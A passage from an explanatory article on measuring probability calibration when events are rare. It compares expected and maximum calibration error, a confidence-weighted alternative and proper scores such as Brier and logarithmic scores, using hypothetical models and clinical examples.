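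Few events also make the miscalibration part too large, because isotonic regression normally uses the same cases to correct the forecasts and to score them. It gives a probability of 0% to every case ranked below the lowest-ranked event, and 100% to the highest-ranked case if that case is an event. Even perfect forecasts then seem to need correction. Dimitriadis and colleagues acknowledge this small-sample bias. Fitting on separate data removes it, though the measured gain from correction can then be negative. Because of these problems and the instability that Huang and colleagues saw, the two-parameter conversion is the safer choice when there are only a few dozen events.

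### Why expected calibration error is not enough

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, describes expected calibration error, or ECE, as the measure that scientific publications usually report. It is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |average forecast − observed frequency|.

For Model B, the flagged cases contribute 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 to ECE and the others contribute 0.99 × 0.00404 = 0.004. The total is 0.008, less than one percentage point, although B's forecasts of 100% are wrong 40% of the time. B's Brier score is also 0.008, because both measures equal the share of wrong forecasts when every forecast is 0 or 100%. Both are small mainly because 99% of cases are easy non-events. The compressed version of D has an ECE of exactly 0 with ten bins of equal width.

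Another version of ECE, common for classifiers with many classes, compares the model's confidence in its chosen class with its accuracy. B has 100% confidence and 99.2% accuracy, so this version also gives 0.008.

Ferrer and Ramos found the same problem in real data. On one set of voice recordings, where the smaller class made up 1% of cases, a speaker-recognition system had an ECE of 0.2 percentage points, yet recalibration removed 16.7% of its logarithmic score. On another set, where the smaller class made up 2%, the ECE was 8.6 points and recalibration removed 99.6% of the score, which a reader could not have inferred from the ECE alone.

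ECE can also be too high, because chance produces gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies even when the forecasts are calibrated. Suppose a model correctly forecasts practically 1% for each of 10,000 cases, and 100 of them are events. Its ECE would average about 0.002 with ten equal-count bins and about 0.007 with 100 bins, which is nearly as high as B's. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) finds that this bias is larger for better-calibrated models, which makes improvements hard to measure.

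Maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is 0.40 for Model B and so reveals its failure. But a bin that contains one case with a forecast of 50% always has a gap of 0.5, even if 50% is the true probability. *Socrates Loss* (2026), a paper on training calibrated classifiers, omits the measure because sparse bins and rare events can distort it.

In *Beyond ECE*, Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) argue that a gap should count for more when the model is nearly certain. Their measure gives each wrong prediction a weight of 1 / (1 − confidence) and divides the total by the number of cases. Its expected value is 1 for calibrated forecasts, and higher values indicate overconfidence. If B predicted 99.9% and 0.1% instead of 100% and 0%, its 80 errors would each count 1,000 times, for a result of 8. That is eight times as many errors as a calibrated model would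 be expected to make at that confidence. Model D gets exactly 1. The measure is deliberately sensitive to single errors at extreme confidence, which makes it noisy on small samples.

### Should calibration decide which model ranks first?

Ferrer and Ramos recommend measuring calibration only during development and would rank models by a proper score alone. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) objects that a proper score is of limited use for measuring calibration, because a complex model can score well through accuracy alone.

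When events are rare, ranking models by calibration puts D ahead of B but can't separate D from Model A, which gives everyone the base rate. The same problem affects the choice between versions of one model. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney-disease models, compared the original forecasts with two recalibrated versions and kept the one with the lowest ECE. A recalibration that replaced every forecast with the base rate would have had an ECE near 0 and could have been chosen, even though it removes all discrimination.

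The case for reporting calibration separately is stronger. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026) audited models that predict cancer survival from tissue images and genetic data. One model ranked patients well, with a C-index of 0.817 (the equivalent of AUC for survival times), but failed a calibration test in all five rounds of cross-validation. A doctor who tells a patient the predicted probability needs to know about this failure, which neither the ranking nor an overall score would reveal. The paper recommends publishing calibration results beside the C-index and recalibrating before clinical use. *The Loss or the Architecture?* (2026), which also concerns survival models, takes a middle position, preferring strictly proper scores for choosing between models but also reporting calibration.

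For Models B and D, the criteria lead to different choices:

| Criterion | B | D | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0080 | 0.0092 | B |
| Logarithmic score | infinite | 0.038 | D |
| ECE, one bin per forecast value | 0.008 | 0 | D |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.0064 | 0.0092 | B |
| Logarithmic score after recalibration | 0.033 | 0.038 | B |

Ferrer and Ramos's rule selects B under the Brier score and D under the logarithmic score, which they prefer. But by their rule, a developer who can change the model should recalibrate B first, and the recalibrated version beats D on both scores. Someone who insists on calibrated forecasts would reject the original B but would have no reason to reject the recalibrated version. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about models that nobody can correct, or that nobody has tried to correct.

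In those cases, a proper score, weighted toward the relevant decision thresholds if the user knows them, is the better basis for choosing a model. Reporting the observed frequencies still helps users who cannot alter their model, such as the bank that buys Model B.
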